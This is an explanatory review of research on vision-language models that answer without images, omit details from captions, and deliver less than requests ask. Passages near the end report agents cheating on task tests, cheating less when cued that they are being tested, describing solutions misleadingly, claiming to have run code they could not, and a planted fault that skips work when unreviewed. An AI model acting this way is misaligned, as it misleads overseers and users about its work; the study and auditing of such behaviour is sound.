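A good doctor can often make a diagnosis from a case description alone, so a model that scores high on medical questions without seeing the images isn't necessarily using shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of clinical cases named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM cases, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA cases.

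They then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, many as bare as "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. After the correction for chance, GPT-5 kept 38% of its performance without the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about equally well without the images.

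To see where these correct answers came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, the chance level. If GPT-5 had memorised the right diagnoses, it should still have recognised them, so it must have relied on how the original options related to one another, or remembered them as a set. With the image, the same change made the questions easier, and accuracy rose to 90.9%.

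GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, mainly because it often refused to answer. Refusing was the most sensible response to a missing scan, but the test gave no credit for it, so GPT-4o got the lowest score. When the researchers changed one wrong option to "Unknown", accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points. This suggests that the models ruled that option out instead of using it to abstain, since guessing among four options instead of five would add 5 points.

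In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers conclude that models rely on learned links between images and answers, although they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. The result also shows that the models used the images. If GPT-5 had ignored them, it would have kept choosing the old answers and got almost everything wrong.

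### Why training allows it

A model has little reason to learn to use images if it can predict the answers in its training data from the questions alone. Ahmed and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form. They compare the best possible model that uses both the question and the image with the best possible one that uses the question alone. The difference in their average training error is

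H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions with a certain wording. The image can then remove at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so a model loses less by ignoring the image.

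Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model for how it responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. This would explain why answers lean towards disease, because the medical images in training data tend to show something noteworthy.

The second part of this argument was tested by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on different mixtures of examples. The table shows its mirage rate on blank and mismatched images, and how often it failed to answer when shown the right image.

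| Additional training | Mirage rate | Failed to answer with the right image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 2% |
| Right images only | 96% | 0% |
| Right images and blank images | 61% | 0% |
| Right images, blank images and two kinds of wrong image | 6% | 22% |

In training examples with a blank or wrong image, the correct response was to decline to answer. Training on blank images eliminated mirages on blank images, but the mirage rate on wrong images was still 92%. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image left the overall mirage rate at 77%. The model apparently had to be trained on wrong images before it learned to decline when the image was wrong.

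The jump to 96% may also have occurred because the model learned to reply briefly without commenting on the image. Half of the correct answers in the training data were no more than three tokens long. Instructing the model to answer directly had raised its mirage rate almost as much without any training.

### Ignoring an image that is there

A model may also receive an image and still answer from the text alone. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

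They asked the model each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers matched and the wording was very similar, and as grounded if the model said it couldn't see an image when none was given. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these labels from the model's activations when it was given the image. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, they used pairs of paraphrases in which one version produced a mirage-like reply and the other a grounded one.

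The probes did best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. A linear probe on the main activations of each layer was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A text classifier given only the words of the replies was right 62% and 59% of the time, respectively. On the expert medical questions, the probe for Ovis was barely better than the text classifier (68% against 67%).

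The labels are a weak point because a model that gives the same answer with and without the image hasn't necessarily ignored the image. Its guess may have been right, and the image may have confirmed it. Some probes reached 97% by using the difference between activations with and without the image, but they may partly have detected the model's reply without the image, which the labels depend on.

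Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that models produce some mirages by working out an answer from the text alone, and others by forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answering from that. They base this on differences between benchmarks. On VQA-RAD, 98% of the questions that produced mirages seemed to require an image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. For Ovis, the text of the question made the right answer more likely on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA but less likely on VQA-RAD.

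The distinction matters because removing textual cues from a benchmark would address only the first source. But the researchers present the distinction as a hypothesis. To confirm it, they would need to change the proposed representation and show that the model's answers change with it.

### Asking for a better view

When a model is given an image that shows too little, the most useful response may be to ask for another one. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models would do this, using unclear pictures such as objects hidden behind blocks, blurred photographs and unfinished sketches. At each step, a model could name the object, say it didn't know, or choose a suggestion such as moving the blocks. A useful suggestion produced a clearer picture.

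The models identified 79.8% of the objects in clear pictures but averaged only about 17.5% when they had to request a better view first. For objects behind blocks, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%. The models could recognise the objects, so most failures came from guessing or giving up too soon.

The gap comes partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They removed pictures that models could often identify at first sight, which lowered average accuracy on the first picture from 32.5% to 6.4%. Removing them makes sense in a test of whether models ask for help, but the results don't show how often models fail on unclear pictures in general.

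Models that asked for help more often were not necessarily better at identifying what would help. De Min and colleagues replaced the useful suggestions with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B then chose a suggestion 49% of the time, up from 37%. Its earlier requests may have come from a tendency to avoid saying "I don't know". Hints about what to do raised average accuracy to only 25.8%, and in 16% of cases the models kept asking until they ran out of steps.

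When models had to reply in their own words instead of choosing from answer options, even the best one made a valid suggestion only about 11% of the time. Training helped more. De Min and colleagues rewarded two small models for correct answers and useful requests on two of the seven kinds of picture. One model's average accuracy across all seven rose from 4.5% to 40.7%, including gains on kinds it had not trained on. The other improved from 11.0% to 38.6% when the reward for a request was smaller than the reward for a correct answer. When the rewards were equal, it kept asking for better views and rarely named the object.

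## What do models leave out when asked to describe an image in full?

A model asked to describe a whole image can leave out a detail even when it can answer a question about that detail correctly. This is the opposite of what happened in LazyBench, where models described details correctly after getting yes/no questions about them wrong.

This matters when a caption replaces the image. *Read Before You Use* (2026) took 245 stored memories and replaced their images with captions. All of the memories had originally contained enough information to answer a question, but only 61% still did with captions by GPT-4o mini, and 67% with captions by Qwen3-VL-4B. In one example, the answer depended on which dates on a whiteboard were crossed out, and the captions didn't mention that any were.

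### Can a caption replace the image?

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, measured this loss on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. The images are everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes that a robot might have to deal with. The test has four steps:

1. The model under test writes a caption for an image.
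2. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answers the questions using only the caption.
3. The model under test answers the same questions from the image itself.
4. The researchers subtract the accuracy in step 2 from the accuracy in step 3.

Experts listed the information that people in each field need, such as a product's material or a table's headers, and three OpenAI models wrote questions based on these lists. The researchers dropped any question that Qwen2.5-72B could often answer without the image or caption, so that model can't easily make up for a poor caption by guessing.

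Except on yes/no questions, the reader can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption". A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and "cannot answer" scores 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options. With four options that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 a guess would score on average. A caption that omits a detail therefore scores better than one that gets it wrong. The comparison between image and caption uses plain accuracy, which gives no credit for "cannot answer".

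Accuracy fell by 9.2 to 16.4 points for proprietary models and by 11 to 32.4 for open models when the reader had only their captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B would look almost equal on a test that only asked questions about images, where they scored about 90% and 89% (1.1 points apart). With their captions, the reader got 73.6% and 56.4% right, a difference of 17.2 points.

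GPT-5 scored about 98% from the images, but it was also used to help select the questions. A question went straight into the benchmark if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both picked the expected answer from the image, and people reviewed the rest. This probably raised both models' image scores and widened their gaps. Claude and LLaVA were not used to select questions.

The gaps also include errors unrelated to omission. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many, because a model's score exceeds its accuracy only through the credit for "cannot answer". For Claude, the difference is 5.4 points. Each "cannot answer" earns at least 0.30, so the reader chose it on at most 18% of questions, or about two thirds of the 26% it failed to get right. The same calculation gives at most about three quarters for LLaVA and half for GPT-5. The remaining failures were wrong answers. Some must have come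 from false statements in the captions or the reader's own mistakes, and others from yes/no questions that the caption didn't address, where the reader had to guess.

### Facts that models know but don't state

CaptionQA compares averages. CAPability, a benchmark that Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced in *What Is a Good Caption?*, checks the same fact in both formats. It contains nearly 11,000 images and videos, each labelled with one fact, such as an object's colour or the camera angle. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether a model's caption stated the fact correctly, got it wrong or left it out. The model also answered a direct question about the fact. The "know but cannot tell" rate is

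(facts the model got right when asked, but omitted or got wrong in the caption) / (all facts it got right when asked)

If a model answers 80 questions correctly and its captions correctly state 60 of those 80 facts, the rate is 25%.

The average rate ranged from 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 43% for Qwen2-VL-72B, although all seven models answered between 67% and 71% of the direct questions correctly. These are GPT-4o's results, in per cent, for six kinds of fact in images.

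| Fact | Caption mentions it | Direct question right | Know but cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of the image | 100 | 79 | 4 |
| Text in the image | 89 | 81 | 7 |
| Camera angle | 100 | 72 | 16 |
| Colour of an object | 74 | 73 | 27 |
| Position of two objects | 62 | 80 | 35 |
| Number of objects | 45 | 47 | 55 |

The measure doesn't separate omissions from mistakes. GPT-4o's captions always mentioned the camera angle, so its 16% there consists entirely of wrong statements.

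Lucky guesses can also inflate the rate, because most of the direct questions were multiple choice. If the counting questions had four options, GPT-4o could have scored its 47% by knowing about 30% of the counts and guessing the rest. Its captions also stated about 30% of the counts correctly, so much of the 55% could then be lucky guesses.

Colour gives better evidence, because the models had to name the colour in their own words. The rate for colour ranged from 24% to 40% across the seven models. GPT-4o failed mostly by omission. Its captions left out the colour of the chosen object about 26% of the time and got it wrong about 9%.

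Colour was relevant to the task, because the prompt told the models to give the name, number, colour and relative position of each object, as well as the scene, style, camera angle and any text. The models nearly always covered style and camera angle, which take one phrase each, but often skipped colours and counts, which they had to give for every object.

The prompt's request for a single paragraph may explain some of these omissions, even though they look like doing only the easy part of a job. A busy picture may contain dozens of objects, and the one tested could be minor, because it was picked at random from lists that several models had compiled. A person following the same instructions would probably leave out some minor objects too.

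### Does a more demanding request help?

A general request doesn't tell a model which details matter, so leaving some out may be sensible. Yang and colleagues compared four prompts. The first asked for a very short caption, and the second said "Describe this image in detail." The third asked for a very long caption that was as comprehensive as possible. The fourth listed the benchmark's topics, such as colour or the distance between objects, and told the model to skip any that didn't apply.

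The table shows the percentage of questions the reader answered correctly from the captions, averaged over the four kinds of image. The lengths are averages for all 24 models tested. The last column adds each model's published gap to its accuracy with the simple prompt.

| Model | Short (22 words) | Simple (356 words) | Long (510 words) | Topic list (650 words) | From the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
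| GPT-5 | 38 | 89 | 89 | 79 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | 87 | 89 | 84 | 98 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 42 | 85 | 85 | 63 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 74 | 76 | 76 | 90 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 28 | 56 | 60 | 52 | 89 |

Nobody could fit the answers to 50 questions into 22 words, so the low scores for short captions aren't a sign of laziness. The long prompt is a better test because it asks for everything. If models left details out only because the user didn't seem to want them, this prompt should have brought many of them back. Captions became more than 40% longer, but accuracy rose by an average of only 0.35 points across the benchmark's 25 question categories.

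One reason may be that some of the questions concern details that hardly anyone would think to mention. One question is whether the umbrella-like canopy above a scooter is open or closed. It is open, but the reader couldn't learn this from any model's caption. To include this detail, a model would have to pick it out as worth reporting, whereas the question directs the model to the canopy and supplies the two possible answers. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can find the fact when directed to it, not that it had noticed the fact and left it out of its caption.

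Listing the topics lowered accuracy in 23 of the 25 categories compared with the long prompt, even though it produced the longest captions. GPT-5's accuracy on documents dropped from 89% to 65%. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to imitate the list, filling in each heading with a brief, template-like phrase. The permission to skip topics may also have contributed. Claude lost less than a point, so the drop isn't inevitable.

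The models wrote more words but conveyed less, which is hard to explain as simply saving effort. The list of topics was also much less specific than a direct question. For example, "colour" doesn't indicate whether the reader will need the colour of the car or of the driver's gloves.

### Caption length in newer models

Newer models still differ widely in how much they include. In *CapProbe*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the prompt "Please describe this image in detail" for 346 images. A text-only model then tried to answer about 74 questions per image from each caption, and could decline when the caption didn't contain the answer. Coverage is the share of questions it attempted.

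| Captioning model | Average length in tokens | Coverage | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 51% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58% | 93% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 409 | 59% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 409 | 66% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 74% | 93% |

Accuracy on the attempted questions was almost the same for all 13 models, so they differed mainly in how much they left out. Longer descriptions covered more, with a correlation of about 0.88. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, covered more than GPT-5.5 but used almost twice as many tokens. GPT-5.5 probably covered less because it kept its description shorter, not because it saw less than the small model. It conveyed more correct answers per token than any other model except GPT-4o on one of the two measures of density.

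Whether these omissions are laziness or good editing depends on what the user wanted. If a user asks a text model for ten examples and gets six, the answer is obviously incomplete, but a request to describe an image "in detail" doesn't specify how much to include.

The two Qwen models in the table wrote equally long captions but differed by 7 points, so length isn't the only factor. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage because it helped write the questions. Huang and colleagues didn't report how the models answered the same questions from the images, so their results show how much the captions omitted, but not how much of the omitted information the models knew.

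### Fewer invented details, fewer real ones

CapProbe's questions concern things that are in the picture, so a caption can include an invented object without lowering its score if no question is about that object. The steady accuracy in CapProbe therefore doesn't show that models can add detail without adding errors. Studies that count invented objects find that more detailed captions tend to contain more of them.

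Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, examined four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had trained to invent fewer objects. In captions of 500 photographs, false mentions fell from 14% of all object mentions in the original model to between 3% and 12%. But the captions also named fewer of the objects present, down from 81% to between 65% and 76%. Most of the captions were only slightly shorter than the original model's, and one version's were longer, so a word count would not have revealed the loss.

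Lee tested how much of the improvement came from naming fewer things by making the original model stop sooner. A model ends its reply by producing a special token, and raising that token's score at every step makes the reply end earlier. Lee raised the score until the original model named as many real objects as each trained version. For three of the four versions, stopping sooner was enough to reproduce 58% to 86% of the reduction in false mentions, across two sets of photographs. The fourth version had improved too little for a reliable estimate.

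Lee also made those three trained versions write longer captions. This recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, because about 95% of the additional object mentions repeated something already in the caption. The original model's caption of the same picture named about half of the missing kinds of object, so the training had evidently made the models leave out objects that the original could name. LLaVA-1.5-7B is an old, small model, but CaptionQA's long prompt had a similarly weak effect on much stronger ones.

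Changing a model's attention can have the same side effect as training. A method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reduced invented objects but also cut the average caption from 61 words to 30 and the share of real objects named from 78% to 70%.

Training can teach this caution if it penalizes false statements more reliably than omissions. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-VL-32B to write captions that a judge model would score highly. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, the captions contained fewer invented details but became much shorter and left out more facts. When the judge instead listed individual errors, including omissions, the captions stayed longer and struck a better balance between avoiding invented details and including facts. The omissions under the single score came from a strategy that the scoring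 rewarded, regardless of what the model could see.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, split long captions from six models into quarters and compared each sentence with a detailed human description of the same image. Sentences that contradicted the description were most common in the middle, where models tend to add finer details. The captions became vaguer towards the end. The share of content that neither matched nor contradicted the description rose from 10% in the first quarter to 28% in the last. A typical example is a remark that the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant.

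Of these failures, such padding is the closest to laziness in the everyday sense, because it makes a caption longer without describing anything in particular. But the 28% also includes any correct details that the human writer left out. In three of the six models, contradictions were less common in the last quarter than in the first, so some of the vagueness may have replaced details that the models would otherwise have invented.

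## When do models deliver less than a request asks for?

A model under-delivers when it gives fewer parts, items or words than the request plainly asked for. This is easier to check in text than in image descriptions, because a request for eight items, 1,000 words or a complete piece of code sets a clear target.

### GPT-4 Turbo's missing code

Complaints that models did less than they were asked became common in late 2023, after OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo. Programmers found that the model often left code unfinished, with a comment such as "add logic here" in place of part of the program.

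Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* measures the problem. Aider is a tool that sends a user's code and request to a language model and applies the edits the model returns. On its usual test of 133 short Python exercises, GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three, the ones with the most code. Aider's developer therefore built a test of 89 harder tasks, chosen to provoke laziness.

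In each task, the model is given a large file from a popular open-source project and has to move one function out of a class (a bundle of related code) so that it stands alone. This is little more than cutting and pasting. A program checks that the edited file is valid Python, that the new function is about as big as the original and that the class has shrunk by about the same amount. If the model has replaced code with a comment, the new function will be too small to pass.

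In Aider's existing format, the model writes the passage to find and its replacement. With this format, GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and left lazy comments in 12. The developer then switched to unified diffs, a standard format that marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. The pass rate rose to 61%, and lazy comments appeared in four tasks. Programs usually read diffs, so the developer suspects the format discourages informal notes to a human reader.

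The "3X" in the title refers to the lazy comments, which explain only a small part of the scores. In the old format, the model failed about 71 tasks, and at most 12 of those failures involved a lazy comment. The new format added about 36 passes but removed the comments from only eight tasks. The model may have dropped other code without leaving a comment. But it also made clerical errors, such as misquoting the lines it was meant to replace, and some formats make these errors more likely than others. Much of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to laziness.

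The older GPT-4 from June 2023 passed 26% of the tasks in the old format and 59% with diffs, but 28% of the files were too long for it to process. It passed 36% and 82% of the tasks whose files it could process. These higher rates give some support to users who thought the new model was worse, unless the longest files were also the hardest.

Some users tried emotional appeals. The developer tested a prompt in which the user claimed to be blind, to have no hands and to be traumatised by truncated code, and offered a $2,000 tip. The prompt lowered the scores in both formats.

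In January 2024, OpenAI released its first attempt to fix "laziness", an updated GPT-4 Turbo preview that it said would complete tasks such as writing code more thoroughly. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports mixed results on Aider's own test. The update beat the November preview in the old format but did worse with diffs, and Aider's developer judged it lazier overall. That April, Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) described the next version as much more prone to lazy coding than either preview.

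### A third of an essay

Ma and Liu looked for the same problem in prose. They asked GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model to explain several topics in quantum physics, list 8 to 10 challenges in aligning AI with human values, and write a 1,000-word essay. The models answered each request once as written and once with an added instruction to be as detailed, exhaustive and long as possible.

| Model and request | Words by default | Words when told to be exhaustive | What the default answer lacked |
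|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, physics | 313 | 552 | 2 of 5 topics |
| GPT-4o, list | 299 | 269 | At least 3 of the 8–10 items |
| GPT-4o, essay | 326 | 988 | About two thirds of the length |
| DeepSeek, physics | 152 | 414 | Most of the expected content |
| DeepSeek, essay | 130 | 712 | 87% of the length |

GPT-4o's essay is the clearest case: the request was for 1,000 words, and the model wrote 326. Language models are poor at counting words, but a counting error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The same model wrote 988 words with the added instruction, so it could have met the request the first time.

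The list is harder to explain. GPT-4o stopped after five items without saying that any were missing. The second answer was shorter than the first, despite the instruction to be exhaustive. Ma and Liu conclude that a preference for brevity can override what the user asks for. But they don't say how many items the second answer contained, and it could have listed more items in fewer words.

The experiment is too small to show how common under-delivery is, because it used one request of each kind and its results cover only five combinations of model and request. The researchers also raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0 to 0.7 when they added the instruction. Either change could have affected the length, although randomness alone would be unlikely to triple an essay.

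They measured completeness partly by checking each answer for expected keywords and similar phrases. This gave GPT-4o's list a score of 0.90 out of 1, even though it lacked at least three of the items. They published these scores only for the default answers. The longer physics answers may have covered the missing topics or expanded on those already there. The word counts don't show which, since longer captions often added little new information in the image description tests.

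### Many instructions at once

A model may also miss part of a request because the request has many parts. Ma and Liu cite a 2024 paper by Harada and colleagues, *Curse of Instructions*, which measured how often models followed every instruction in a prompt. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as the number of instructions rose. Given ten instructions, GPT-4o followed all of them only 15% of the time.

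A simple calculation shows why the rate falls so fast. If a model follows each instruction with probability p, and success on one doesn't affect the others, it follows all n of them with probability

pⁿ

If a model followed each instruction 90% of the time, it would follow all of five instructions 59% of the time and all of ten 35%. Ma and Liu note that the measured 15% is lower, and take this as a sign that errors compound. But the 90% was only an example, and a model that follows each instruction 83% of the time would also follow all ten about 15% of the time, without any interaction between them.

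That model would miss fewer than two out of ten instructions on average. An all-or-nothing score makes these occasional misses look like a general failure to follow instructions. To show that instructions interfere with one another, researchers would need to compare how often a model follows an instruction alone with how often it follows the same instruction alongside nine others.

Tasks with many steps raise a similar problem. In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models that use external tools, for example to look up a booking and then change it. They combined simple requests into longer ones and found that accuracy fell as the number of subtasks grew. They call the behaviour behind many of these failures "lazy reasoning", in which models write a great deal of reasoning that achieves little.

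The researchers sampled Qwen3-8B's reasoning 20 times for each request and sorted its steps into four types: breaking the task into parts, revising earlier steps, checking results and drawing inferences. In conversations that needed several rounds of tool use, the model spent much of its reasoning on revision and hardly ever broke the task into parts. The researchers counted reasoning as lazy if its length and amount of revision passed certain thresholds. Lazy reasoning was more common in the kinds of task the model failed more often.

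A model that is stuck on a hard task will write and revise more, so this correlation doesn't show that the long reasoning caused the failures. Xu and colleagues suggest that models fall back on trial and error when they can't plan. The more informative result is that accuracy rose when a prompt made the model split up the task and carry out the parts in order. The model could evidently do more of the task than its first attempts suggested, as long as the prompt told it how to organise the work.

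They then trained the model on examples of tasks already split into parts, and afterward trained it with rewards for correct tool use. Its accuracy on multi-round tasks rose from 33% to 64%. Some of that gain may come from extra practice with tools rather than better planning. xLAM2-8B, a model of the same size that other developers trained specifically for tool use, scored 69% without this method.

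### Giving up early or taking a shortcut

An agent, a model that works through a task over many steps by running programs or using other tools, can also stop too soon. But stopping early is an imperfect measure of low effort, because the model may have finished or correctly judged that more work won't help. It is lazy only if the same model would have achieved more by continuing.

A model could also give up because it wrongly believes the target is out of reach, rather than because of a general tendency to save effort. A tester could distinguish the two causes by telling the model that someone has already reached the target. If the model then works longer, it probably stopped early the first time because of that mistaken belief.

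An agent can also deliver less by taking a shortcut that passes the task's test without doing the work. Goodhart Labs is building a benchmark of this kind of cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), from the same group, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs. The next lowest rate was about 30%, for Claude Opus 5.5.

In one task with an obvious way to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

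Fable 5.2's choice therefore seems to depend partly on whether it thinks it is being tested, not only on how much work the honest route takes. But peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this one comes from one task and one added sentence. The rates also don't show whether the model worked harder on the task when it didn't take the shortcut.

A model can cheat without obviously saving effort. On a public programming task with known flaws, for which peralice had raised the target score, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured and tuned its code to the test's own examples.

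### Reporting work that the model didn't do

If a chatbot lists five items instead of eight, the user can count them. An agent's user may see only a final report, so it is harder to notice that the agent did less than it was asked to, especially if the report is wrong. According to peralice, Fable 5.2 in some runs described its solution with slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. The description was convincing enough that peralice at first thought the automatic graders had wrongly accused the model of cheating.

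An open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it had no way to run any. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers' own test prompts showed no sign of this behaviour, and that only a large automated search by another team had found prompts that set it off. The behaviour is closer to a mirage, in which a model describes an image it never received, than to laziness, in which a model avoids work it could have done. For the user, though, the result is much the same as if the model had skipped a check and reported that it had passed.

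Kane and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could find laziness that appears only in certain circumstances. They trained a copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to complete only some of the items in a list when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the answer. Otherwise, it was supposed to finish the list. They compared it with a control model without this fault, and did the same for four other planted faults.

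Ten attempts to elicit the hidden behaviours failed to distinguish the altered models from their controls. The researchers then tried a less direct method, training each altered model and its control on 450 blatant examples of the fault while adjusting only a small, random fraction of the parameters. Models that already had the fault learned sooner than their controls to show it widely.

Laziness was the hardest of the five faults to detect this way. It was easiest to detect when training could adjust 10% to 50% of the parameters, compared with 3% to 10% for most of the others. When the researchers allowed only 5%, even the model with the planted laziness learned poorly from the examples. They suspect the format caused this, because the lazy answers were incomplete lists while the other faults appeared in ordinary prose.

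The experiment shows that a model can finish every list in an ordinary test and still skip items when a cue suggests that nobody will check. It doesn't show that any developer's model does this, because the researchers put the fault in this one themselves.

### Why might a model stop short?

Ma and Liu suspect that training rewards short answers. Developers often adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, or a second model that predicts those ratings. If raters give long-winded answers lower scores, the model may learn to stop early even when a user asks for more. GPT-4o's essay fits this idea, since one extra instruction brought it close to the requested length.

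But the same kind of training can also make answers longer. Ma and Liu cite research in which reward models favoured longer, more detailed answers and so encouraged models to ramble. They suggest that developers then overcorrected, though they didn't examine how any model was trained. A direct test would compare a model's responses to the same requests for long answers before and after the training stage that uses human ratings.

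Limits on output length don't explain the missing essay text well. A reply that hits a fixed limit breaks off, often in mid-sentence, but GPT-4o's list ended with a complete fifth item. GPT-4o also later wrote three times as much in answer to the same request. A limit could matter more when a model has to reproduce thousands of lines of code. However, Aider's tasks only required the model to move one function, and it completed many more of them after the format changed.

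Developers have a financial reason to prefer short answers, because every token takes computing power. That preference would affect answers only through something else, such as the rewards used in training or a default effort setting that limits how much the model reasons. A short answer looks the same whether the developer wanted to save money or raters disliked long replies, so tests of the finished model can't separate the two causes.

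Forgetting doesn't explain much either. In another experiment, Ma and Liu gave each model 12 facts or rules at the start of a conversation, followed by turns of 400 to 800 words of irrelevant and sometimes contradictory text. DeepSeek still had all 12 right after 200 turns, and GPT-4o after about 140, when the researchers stopped for lack of time. A model that can do this shouldn't forget the number eight in a short request.

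However, remembering an instruction is easier than carrying it out. The models also repeated the facts in their summaries, so they had recent copies to draw on. A long answer has no such reminders unless the model writes them. The model must keep comparing what it has written with what the user requested, and it can fail to do so even if it has forgotten nothing.

Harada and colleagues' results suggest that this explains some of the failures. When models checked their answers against the instructions and corrected them, the share of answers that followed every instruction roughly doubled. The models must therefore have been able to follow some instructions that they had missed the first time. For GPT-4o, a doubling from 15% would still leave about 70% of the ten-instruction answers incomplete, so either the checking was unreliable or some combinations of instructions were too hard for the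 model.

A belief that the task is infeasible could explain why an agent gives up on a difficult target, but it hardly explains why GPT-4o would stop at five challenges in AI alignment, since listing three more is no harder than listing the first five. A useful follow-up to a request like that is to point out how many items are missing and ask only for those. If the model supplies good ones, it could have included them the first time, and the first answer was lazy. If it repeats itself or invents weak ones, it may have stopped because it had no good ones left.

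## What makes models answer with more care?

The simplest remedy is to have a model describe the relevant detail before it answers the closed question. Zhao and colleagues tried this describe-first prompting on five models, and it raised the yes/no accuracy of each by 11 to 24 points. Developers can also change a model's training, give it tools for inspecting an image or let it reason for longer. These methods often raise scores too, but much of the improvement can come from something other than the model looking more closely at the image.

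### Describing the detail first

In the motorcycle racer example, the prompt told the model to describe the outfit on his upper body and then answer whether the suit was long-sleeved. Zhao and colleagues reported a gain of 24.76 points for GPT-4o, but its accuracy rose from 60.4% to 71.3%, or 10.9 points. The table shows gains recalculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Asked directly (%) | After describing (%) | Gain (points) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
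|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 71.3 | 10.9 | 15 of 40 | 4 of 61 |
| GPT-4V | 28.7 | 52.5 | 23.8 | 30 of 72 | 6 of 29 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 50.5 | 64.4 | 13.9 | 22 of 50 | 8 of 51 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.7 | 52.5 | 17.8 | 27 of 66 | 9 of 35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 34.7 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 24 of 66 | 8 of 35 |

The last two columns are a reconstruction. Zhao and colleagues report that the prompt fixed about 40% of lazy cases, but their percentages work out to whole numbers of answers only if they are shares of all the wrong yes/no answers. If so, the prompt corrected 118 of 294 wrong answers (40%), and the accuracies imply that it also made 35 of 211 right answers wrong (17%).

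A wrong description can lead to a wrong answer because the answer builds on it. A model that has just written that the camera is at a runner's side will probably agree that the picture is a side view. This could happen with GPT-4o on the six details that it described wrongly but got right when asked directly.

Describing a detail correctly doesn't guarantee a correct answer about it. GPT-4o could describe 85 of the details correctly, but it answered only 72 of the yes/no questions correctly after describing the details.

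Every correct yes/no answer in LazyBench is "no", so a prompt that only made models say "no" more often would also have raised their scores. Zhao and colleagues didn't test describe-first prompting on the reversed questions. The multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, and the gains on them were smaller, from 1 point for LLaVA to 12 for GPT-4V. Describe-first prompting needs no training or special access, but the user has to wait and pay for a description even when a one-word answer would be enough.

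### Learned prompt tokens

Closed questions draw less attention to the relevant object, so Fan and colleagues trained a small addition to the prompt that brings the attention back. The addition is eight vectors placed between the question and the instruction on how to answer. The model processes these vectors as if they were words, and its own parameters stay fixed.

For training, they took 10,000 questions about images and had a language model rewrite each one in open, yes/no and multiple-choice form. They then adjusted the eight vectors to reduce two kinds of error: wrong answers, and differences between the model's attention on the closed question and on the open one. In outline, the objective is

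loss = answer error + 5w × [(E_closed − E_open)² + D(p_closed, p_open)]

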